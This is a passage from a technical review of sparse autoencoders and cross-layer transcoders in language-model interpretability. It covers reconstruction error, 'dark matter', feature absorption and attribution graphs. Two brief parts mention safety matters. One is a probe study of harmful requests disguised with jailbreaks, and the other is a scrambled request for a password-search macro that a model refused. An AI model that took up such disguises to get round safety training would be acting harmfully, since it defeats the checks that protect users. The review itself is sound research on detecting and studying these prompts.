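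The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on the dictionary's size, so researchers call it irreducible. With 128 active features, the formula gives an error of about 0.34 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.23 for one of 16.8 million. For an unlimited number of features it gives 0.18, so if the trend continued, nearly a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became.

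Gao and colleagues were unsure whether the error should have such a floor, but their fits were much better with one. They suggest that activations may contain noise, or structure that isn't made of sparse features. They also found that within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model of March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Many features in the larger SAEs were "dead", meaning that they did not activate on any of 10 million sample tokens. In the largest SAE, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million in use.

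One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. When the team raised it to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on many kinds of programming error. When the team set it far below zero, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

The team then looked for concepts that the model could write about but that had no feature in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Rarer concepts were more likely to be missing. A dictionary with N live features had roughly an even chance of containing a concept that occurred once in N tokens. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have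 an even chance of containing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Information can be present even when no single feature represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. Even so, they thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

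### Errors that do more harm than noise

In 2024 the researcher Wes Gurnee tested on GPT-2 small whether an SAE's errors resemble random noise, which a model might mostly ignore. Neither the size of the error nor the rise in loss shows whether they do. Gurnee replaced an activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, and compared how much each changed the model's next-token probabilities. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed them about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Shrinkage didn't cause the gap, and the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so it didn't come merely from errors building up across a text.

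The result holds beyond GPT-2. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, repeated the test on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and found that the SAE's errors did about 3 times as much damage as random ones, although the SAE explained 86.4% of the variance.

Geometry probably accounts for part of the gap. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a random error spreads evenly over all of them. If the landmark model were the same size, a random error with a squared length of 10 would have a squared length of only about 0.013 along the direction that carries the city, and the model would still answer correctly. The SAE's error was just as large, but all of it lay in that direction. An SAE that misses a feature will tend to err along directions that the model uses. This fits the finding in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear formula can predict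 about half of the error vector from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were pure noise.

Another explanation, proposed by Claflin, is that a plain sum of features may fail to capture what they mean together. For example, "surprise" means something different beside "birthday" than beside "diagnosis". Claflin therefore added a component that predicts the SAE's error from its active features, using both a weighted sum of them and products of pairs. This reduced the damage from 2.99 to 2.1 times that of random errors. But the weighted sum alone achieved the full reduction of 29.8%, while the products alone achieved 0.9%. In a second design, which trained everything together, the weighted sum alone achieved 50.9% and the products alone 8.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the weighted sum, which doesn't model combinations, and Claflin accepts that a much larger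 SAE might have learned some of it. The experiments still suggest that combinations matter a little.

### Better scores and few better results

SAE researchers spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. To find out whether this made SAEs more useful, Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs, of seven designs, on eight measures. Some measures tested whether single features matched known concepts, and others tested whether changing a few features could remove one piece of knowledge without affecting the rest. Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first features have to give a rough reconstruction without the rest. It did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction and sparsity but was much better at keeping separate concepts in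 separate features.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a practical problem, detecting when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. The usual method is a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, trained on labelled examples. The team expected a probe built from a few SAE features to work better on new kinds of prompt, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

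They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They then tested the probes on prompts from other collections, disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. The test prompts also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

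The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

These results alone don't show that the SAE described the model badly. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case a good dictionary wouldn't have one either, and the linear probe may succeed by mixing many concepts. Another of their results is harder to explain this way. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe wasn't limited to a few features, but it still did significantly worse on the new prompts. The reconstructions had apparently lost information from the original activations.

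SAE features helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data: the harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently. But simpler methods might have found it too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results without SAEs when they looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic SAE research, though they still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

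The group nevertheless published a much larger set of dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and 1 million features, so even the largest is far smaller than Anthropic's largest from 2024. For a few SAEs, a final round of training also penalised changes in the model's predictions, which addresses the kind of damage Gurnee measured. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents the release as a resource for studying more complex behaviour and confirms that basic research on SAEs still has a lower priority.

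### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

The floor in Gao and colleagues' formula can't hold for dictionaries of every size. As they point out, an unlimited dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation, and could then reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature. They also note that such a dictionary would have no interesting structure.

Real SAEs can have a milder problem called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a model might represent a pig with one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal". An SAE can instead build everything about mammals into its "pig" feature and turn "mammal" into "mammal, except pigs". Training favours this because the reconstruction is just as good and uses fewer active features. But a researcher who labels the second feature "mammal" will be wrong whenever the text is about pigs. Karvonen and colleagues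 describe how a feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them and fail to activate on the rest for no visible reason.

Nobody knows the right features for a real language model, so researchers can't check whether an SAE has found them. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations whose features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and formed each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

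In one version of the test, all the features were equally common. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, learned directions close to only 3 of the 3,200. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features, perhaps because its strict limit left fewer ways to reconstruct the data well using other directions. In the second, more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

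Real activations may be harder for an SAE, because these artificial features occurred independently of one another and real ones often don't. They could also be easier in some ways, since a trained network may not arrange its features at random. So the percentages can't be applied to GPT-4 or Claude. The experiment does show that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance, a little above the 65% that Templeton and colleagues gave as their minimum, and still miss nearly all the features that produced the data. According to a theoretical analysis by Zhang, Wang and Wang, standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

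Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on a real model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They compared normal SAEs with ones whose training was restricted. In one restricted kind, the dictionary's directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. In another, each direction could move only within a limited angle of its random starting point.

The second kind did nearly as well as normal SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE, and its features were almost as easy to interpret, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90. It also did as well as a normal SAE on a test of editing facts, in which researchers change a few features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on such tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

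The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because these SAEs could still learn a good deal. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which let them move by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that moves that far can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.02. The SAEs with fully fixed random directions are a better test of what learning adds, and they did clearly worse. They explained 58% of the variance and scored at most 0.62 on editing facts, against 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. But they scored 0.70, the same as the normal SAE, when the task was to find a single feature that matched a concept such as a profession or a language. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

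In a related check, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies had learned nothing, so they contained no learned concepts for an SAE to find. A language model described each feature, and the feature's score measured how well the model could use that description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

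Random networks can produce features that are easy to describe because the text itself has structure. Even with random weights, the word "Tuesday" produces much the same vector each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a "Tuesday" feature. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the interpretability scores fell almost to chance. They also found that features in later layers of trained models were active on a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random models remained tied to one word or a few. The usual scores had missed this difference. SAEs therefore do pick up something models learn in training, but a high interpretability score is poor evidence that they have done so.

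The best evidence that an SAE feature is part of the model comes from changing it, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. This mainly supports the claim that later layers use the feature's direction. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that finding a feature's direction does not guarantee finding when the feature is active, or vice versa. Templeton and colleagues showed that when the bridge feature is strongly active, the text is nearly always about the bridge. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature is active when its concept comes up.

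Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a feature for a particular bridge, but the model also represents the bridge when that feature is inactive. An account of what activates the feature, however simple, would then explain only some of the cases in which the model recognises the bridge. To break the whole ability down into mindless parts, a researcher would have to explain the other cases too.

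## What the unexplained remainder contains

Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's activations that their dictionaries leave unexplained. The term comes from a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary.

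Olah thought that very rare features might be like dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but can detect by its effects. He thought they might even be the vast majority of all features, though less important because they seldom occur. Some might be "memorization features", of which there would be many, each occurring extremely rarely.

The unexplained remainder may contain more than rare features. A model may also keep some information in nearly every activation, such as how far into the text it is, and a method that looks for a few active features at a time is badly suited to finding it. Other features may be curved, such as the days of the week, which might lie around a circle that no single direction can describe.

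The SAE may also add error. Suppose a text is about basketball and has nothing to do with Chicago, so the activation is (5, 0). If the SAE's Chicago feature switches on by mistake, the reconstruction is (5, 1) and the error is (0, −1). This kind of error makes the remainder larger but doesn't correspond to anything the model represented.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs Smith and Max Tegmark tried to tell these possibilities apart in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 329 SAEs that other teams had trained on Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their formulas on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

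Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error. Leaving out constants, the two main formulas were

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x \qquad \text{and} \qquad e \approx Bx$$

The first predicts only the size of the error, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The second predicts the whole error vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix.

Engels and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the formula accounts for over 90% of the error's size and about half of the error vector. In their detailed results, it usually accounted for 70 to 95% of the variation in size, and for less in the first and last few layers. It accounted for 15 to 72% of the variation in the vector, with lower values for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that used more features at a time.

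They also found that multiplying a small SAE's squared error on a token by one fixed number gave a good estimate of a larger SAE's squared error on the same token. Larger SAEs therefore mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

A weighted sum can predict a squared length when features have fixed strengths. Suppose the error consists of two missing features at right angles, one with strength 3 whenever it is present and the other with strength 2. The squared length is 9 with only the first, 4 with only the second, and 13 with both. A sum of the two strengths, weighted by 3 and 2, gives the same numbers. The error's size should therefore be predictable if the error consists largely of ordinary features that the SAE has not learned. The prediction gets worse when features vary in strength, because doubling a feature's strength doubles the weighted sum but quadruples the squared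 length.

### Predictable but not explained

A linear formula that predicts half of an SAE's error does not explain half of that error. If an SAE always returned zero, for example, its error would be the entire activation. The identity matrix would then predict the error perfectly from the activation without explaining any of it.

This also explains why larger dictionaries score lower. As an SAE learns more features, it removes some of the easily predictable part, so a smaller share of what remains is predictable.

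The formula shows that the predictable part lies along fixed directions that the SAE consistently fails to reconstruct. For Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, the matrix $B$ contains about 12.8 million numbers, none of them labeled. In the earlier example of the SAE that dropped the city, such a matrix could recover the missing direction exactly, but it would not reveal that the direction stood for Rome or Paris, or what later layers did with it.

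$B$ does more than correct shrinkage. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of around 0.5 with the activation. If $B$ only corrected shrinkage, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, and the similarity would be close to 1.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the part that $Bx$ predicts the "linear error" and the rest the "nonlinear error". The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same across dictionaries whose sizes differed more than tenfold, as long as they had a similar number of active features. It fell somewhat in several other layers, where there were fewer SAEs to compare.

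To interpret this, they assumed that an activation is a sum of features $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. If an SAE has learned imperfect versions $\hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i$ of the $m$ most common features, its error is

$$e = \sum_{i>m} w_i y_i \;+\; \text{Dense}(x) \;+\; \sum_{i \le m} \left( w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i \right)$$

The first sum contains the features the SAE has not learned. The last is what they call introduced error, like the false Chicago feature. They suggest that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

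They tested this idea on artificial activations, for which they knew the answer. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations and passed them through the SAE again, adding noise to the input to represent the dense component and to the output to represent introduced error. Their estimates of these two quantities correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. But a similar test on sums of random vectors failed, so the method works only for data with the right structure. It also assumes that a linear formula can't predict the error an SAE introduces, which is false for shrinkage, an introduced error that is perfectly predictable in this way.

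Experiments on real errors gave some support to the division between linear and nonlinear error. For one SAE with about 16,000 features, where the two parts were roughly equal in size, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. Features from the nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences fit two parts that mix the same kinds of error in different proportions better than two parts that are wholly different.

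The nonlinear part of the error matters to the model's predictions. Adding either part back to the SAE's reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear part. But this doesn't show that the nonlinear part contains hidden features, because if it consists of the SAE's own mistakes, adding it back would also lower the loss by cancelling them.

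The team then tried to reduce the nonlinear error in two ways. First, they kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches step by step for the best combination of features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Poor scores from the encoder are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error, though the dictionary's directions could still be wrong.

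The second method used SAE outputs for the previous layer's residual stream and for the attention and MLP outputs that the model then adds to it. A linear formula could predict 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error from these, and 6 to 10% of the total error. Researchers could use this to trace some of the error back to known features, but most of it would remain untraced.

### More features of the same kind

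If the linear error consists partly of rare features, training an SAE on more text about a rare subject should recover some of them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith tested this on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024). They started with an ordinary SAE of 16,384 features. They used a small sample of physics writing to select 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general collection, then trained the SAE further on that text.

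With the same number of active features, the specialised SAE preserved the model's predictions on physics papers better than an SAE further trained on the general collection. More of its features also promoted rare words, many of them physics terms. So at least some dark matter consists of ordinary features that a general dictionary was too small to include. But Muhamed and colleagues chose which rare features to recover, so their results can't be used to estimate how much of the remainder consists of such features.

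The damage from SAE errors also seems less unusual than it did in Gurnee's experiment, which compared them with random errors of the same size. Engels and colleagues report that two follow-up studies instead compared SAE errors with shifts along the difference between two real activations, and found that the damage was no longer unusual. This fits the idea that SAE errors lie along directions the model uses.

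### Features that are nearly always on

Some features in SAE dictionaries are dense, meaning that they are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these features were by-products of SAE training, and some had tried to get rid of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions of the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse features, dense features appeared as usual. Dense features therefore seem to come from the model's activations and not just from the way the SAE is trained.

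Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE's scores can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues worked out what several kinds of dense features do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others in the last layers promote words that begin with a particular letter.

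One pair helps set the model's confidence, a property that sounds mental, largely through division. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall length. A large value in a direction that barely affects the logits therefore makes everything else smaller. If one word would be 7.4 times as probable as another, doubling the length of the stream this way halves the difference between their logits and cuts the ratio to 2.7. Removing the pair made the model more certain, and the effect was much weaker when the team held the division fixed.

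Some pairs seem to change meaning from text to text, though this is less settled. In one passage, one member of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another passage, one was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference. The team pushed the model towards one member of the pair and asked an AI judge whether the continuation matched that member's examples. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may work like a register, a slot that holds whichever topic is current. If so, a fixed label such as "casino" would be wrong, and researchers would have to find out how the model assigns topics to slots.

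These features are in the dictionary, so what they reconstruct is not part of the error, but Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them. The features also span relatively few directions, whereas the dense component in Engels's model is defined as one that no small set of directions can capture. That component could be noise or an unknown kind of representation.

### Curved features

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that Engels and others found days, months and years arranged in circles within two-dimensional slices of a model's activations. Changing the activity in those slices changed the model's answers to questions about dates, which shows that the model used them. But the survey notes that correlated one-dimensional features could also form a circle if the network squeezes them into too few dimensions. Olah suggests that a model placing "midnight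 on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be a sign that the circle is a single continuous feature.

An SAE can reconstruct a circle with four features that point up, down, left and right, but most points then need two of them. With many features spaced around the circle, it can use just one for each point. The error for the worst-placed points is then 15% of their squared length with 8 features and 1.7% with 24. The extra features improve the reconstruction without revealing anything new about the model.

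Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how badly this could go. (A manifold here is a smooth shape such as a circle or the surface of a sphere.) They treated training as a decision about how many dictionary entries to spend on each feature of the model. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and $n$ entries reduce the loss on a feature to $n^{-\beta}$, the best allocation depends on which exponent is larger. When $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number of features that $N$ entries discover grows only as

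$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large captures only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single, very common curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million entries captured just 3 million features. Nearly all the other entries represented the curved one.

It is unclear whether real SAEs waste their entries like this. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on the surfaces of six- to eight-dimensional spheres, where every point has the same strength. When they let strength vary, as it seems to in real models, adding entries beyond about two per dimension stopped helping. They also found few groups of nearly parallel features in real dictionaries for Gemma, although wasteful tiling should produce many. In each of the closest pairs they examined in one dictionary, one feature was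 dead. But the survey mentions another SAE that used 593 features for a cluster around one direction, even though changing that direction hardly affected the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions used two features for the same cluster.

Newer evidence makes curvature harder to dismiss. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 844 SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and measured how far the set of activations in each layer bends away from a flat surface. In the 9-billion-parameter model, this curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew. In both models, measures of shape also predicted results for held-out blocks of layers better than formulas based only on depth.

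Curvature and the number of dimensions rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues varied them separately in 150 artificial shapes. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. This makes curvature a plausible cause of part of the error floor that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4. But in Gemma, Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers, and they don't claim that it would persist for unlimited dictionaries. The shape of the whole cloud of activations also doesn't show which features are curved or what they represent.

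### Traces of training documents

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 conference paper, gives evidence that the remainder carries usable information. It studies whether someone can tell that a document was used to fine-tune a model (to train it further after its main training). The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, then trained separate detectors on the two. In Pythia models, the reconstruction lost some of the evidence that a document had been in the fine-tuning data, but detectors could recover much of that lost evidence from the error.

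Detection worked better with the SAE's error than with its reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE, from six architecture families. Simple differences in document length, vocabulary or vector size did not explain this. Deleting SAE features to make a model forget private documents may therefore leave evidence of those documents behind. The result is also similar to Olah's guess about memorization features, although a detector can work even if no single feature corresponds to a document.

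A detector's success doesn't show that the model uses the detected information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a linear formula can extract a great deal of information even from networks with random weights.

### Room for an organised subsystem

None of these experiments found an organised subsystem in the remainder, meaning a set of parts that work together on some task. They couldn't easily have found one, because they mostly measured averages. A mechanism that is active on one token in a million and produces a quarter of the variance there would account for only 0.000025% of the variance overall. The 247,000 activations in Engels's experiments would probably include no examples of it.

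A frequently used mechanism could also escape notice if its parts looked like separate missing features. A chess experiment that the survey describes suggests how this might happen. A transformer trained on lists of chess moves has to track the board, and the moves determine the correct position, so researchers know what to look for. Linear probes scored 0.98 at reading facts about the board from the activations. The best SAEs scored only 0.48 when each fact had to match a single feature, and 0.85 when several features could contribute to rebuilding the board. The SAEs therefore recovered only part of the board information in the activations. Some of the missing facts may have been spread over several features rather than lost in the error, but this test can't distinguish the two.

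The chess researchers could recognise the gap because they already knew the rules of the game. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for a language model, but researchers can still trace the remainder through the network on a single prompt to see which later parts it affects and how much the answer depends on it.

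## Unexplained steps in attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following a model's computation on a single prompt, including the parts that its features fail to reproduce. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which tokens, features and errors contributed to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tested the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The explanations of the Dallas and "grab it" prompts came from the same method. Other groups have since rebuilt it for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B and reproduced many of the findings, according to a joint report on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

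### Features in place of neurons

An SAE shows what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) studied the computation using a transcoder, a network built like an SAE but trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features can therefore replace the layer's neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

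$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where each matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions in which layer $\ell'$'s features write to layer $\ell$. As with an SAE, training balances squared error, here added up over all layers, against a sparsity penalty.

Models often strengthen the same information in several consecutive layers, and cross-layer features make this easier to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in the first layer.

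The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%.

Replacing every MLP output with its prediction creates a replacement model. Attention works as before, but each layer receives a slightly wrong input, so errors can build up. The best replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, omits this filter and describes the prompts only as coming from the Pile, a large collection of text. Including easy tokens would probably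 have raised the figure, and including tokens that the model gets wrong might have lowered it, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary text.

### How an error becomes a node

The replacement model picks a different token half the time, so it is an unreliable guide to any one answer. The team therefore builds a corrected version for each prompt, called a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream. They then fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values, and correct the transcoder's error in each MLP output. The local replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

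Suppose an MLP adds (4, 3) to the stream at some token, while the transcoder's features add up to (3, 3). The difference, (1, 0), becomes an error node in the graph. If a later feature weights the two numbers by 2 and 1, it receives 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9 from the earlier features and 2 × 1 = 2 from the error node.

The error node has outgoing edges because the team knows its value and can calculate its effect on later features. It has no incoming edges because the team got that value by subtraction, and the transcoder doesn't model how the original MLP computed it from earlier activity. The error would be different on another prompt, so the team would have to measure it again.

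Besides features and errors, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for the most likely outputs. An edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all paths from $s$ to $t$ that run directly along the residual stream or through the fixed attention heads. Everything between $s$ and $t$ is fixed or linear, so the values of a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. The feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold. A feature that works this way is as simple as Dennett's account requires its parts to be, except that some of its inputs come from error nodes.

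In some attribution graphs, most of the steps are unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled and oddly capitalised letters, for an Office macro to search for passwords. The model refused, and features connected with refusal were active at the start of its answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had activated those features or explain how the model apparently recognised the request.

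### Three letters of an acronym

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", although the group is fictional. The attribution graph for this completion has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features active on the word lead to features that promote tokens with its first letter in the right place. All three paths also lead to features that promote "DAG" itself. Features for being inside an acronym that begins with N also raise the score of "DAG".

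The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The team prunes it by keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges, and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

People then group the remaining features by hand. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or capitalizations. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the team drew the three features as one box, called a supernode.

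To test the graph, the researchers went back to the original model and reversed the sign of every feature in a group. Reversing the "Digital" group weakened the features that promote an initial D. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for tokens beginning "DA", as the graph predicted.

Much of the model's apparent understanding of acronyms is copying first letters to the right places. The graph doesn't show how the model finds the right words to copy from. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to.

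### Scoring a graph

To measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the sign of each edge and rescale the weights of the edges into each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of the edge weights along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output.

They use two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also defines. The replacement score is the weighted share of paths from the input tokens to the output that avoid error nodes. The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming edges that don't come from error nodes, with more weight given to more influential nodes.

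Here is an invented graph with one chain of features and two error nodes.

| Node | Influence on the output | Explained input | Input from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "DAG" | 1 | 75%, from "say DAG" | 25% |
| Feature "say DAG" | 0.75 | 60%, from "Digital" | 40% |
| Feature "Digital" | 0.45 | 100%, from the token | 0% |

The only path from the token to the output has strength 1 × 0.6 × 0.75, so the replacement score is 0.45. The graph completeness score is

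$$\frac{1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 1}{1 + 0.75 + 0.45} = \frac{1.65}{2.2} = 0.75$$

The same graph scores three-quarters on completeness but less than half on replacement, because completeness counts each explained step, while the replacement score counts only routes that are free of errors from start to finish.

For the patent-office phrase "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the 18-layer model's graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. These figures come from one illustrative example. They aren't averages and don't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

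The replacement scores differ so much mainly because the cross-layer graphs have shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If each step is 80% explained, a 2.3-step path is about 60% explained. At 78% per step, a 3.7-step path is about 40% explained. This rough calculation comes close to the reported scores.

Newer transcoders for smaller models score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training them, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B at low sparsity.

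Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. A graph for another acronym had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. The diagrams in Anthropic's case studies are even smaller. The team chose not to score them because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary features such as "this is a math problem". Neuronpedia has a stricter version of both scores for such diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that this version counts only the features that someone has put into a group.

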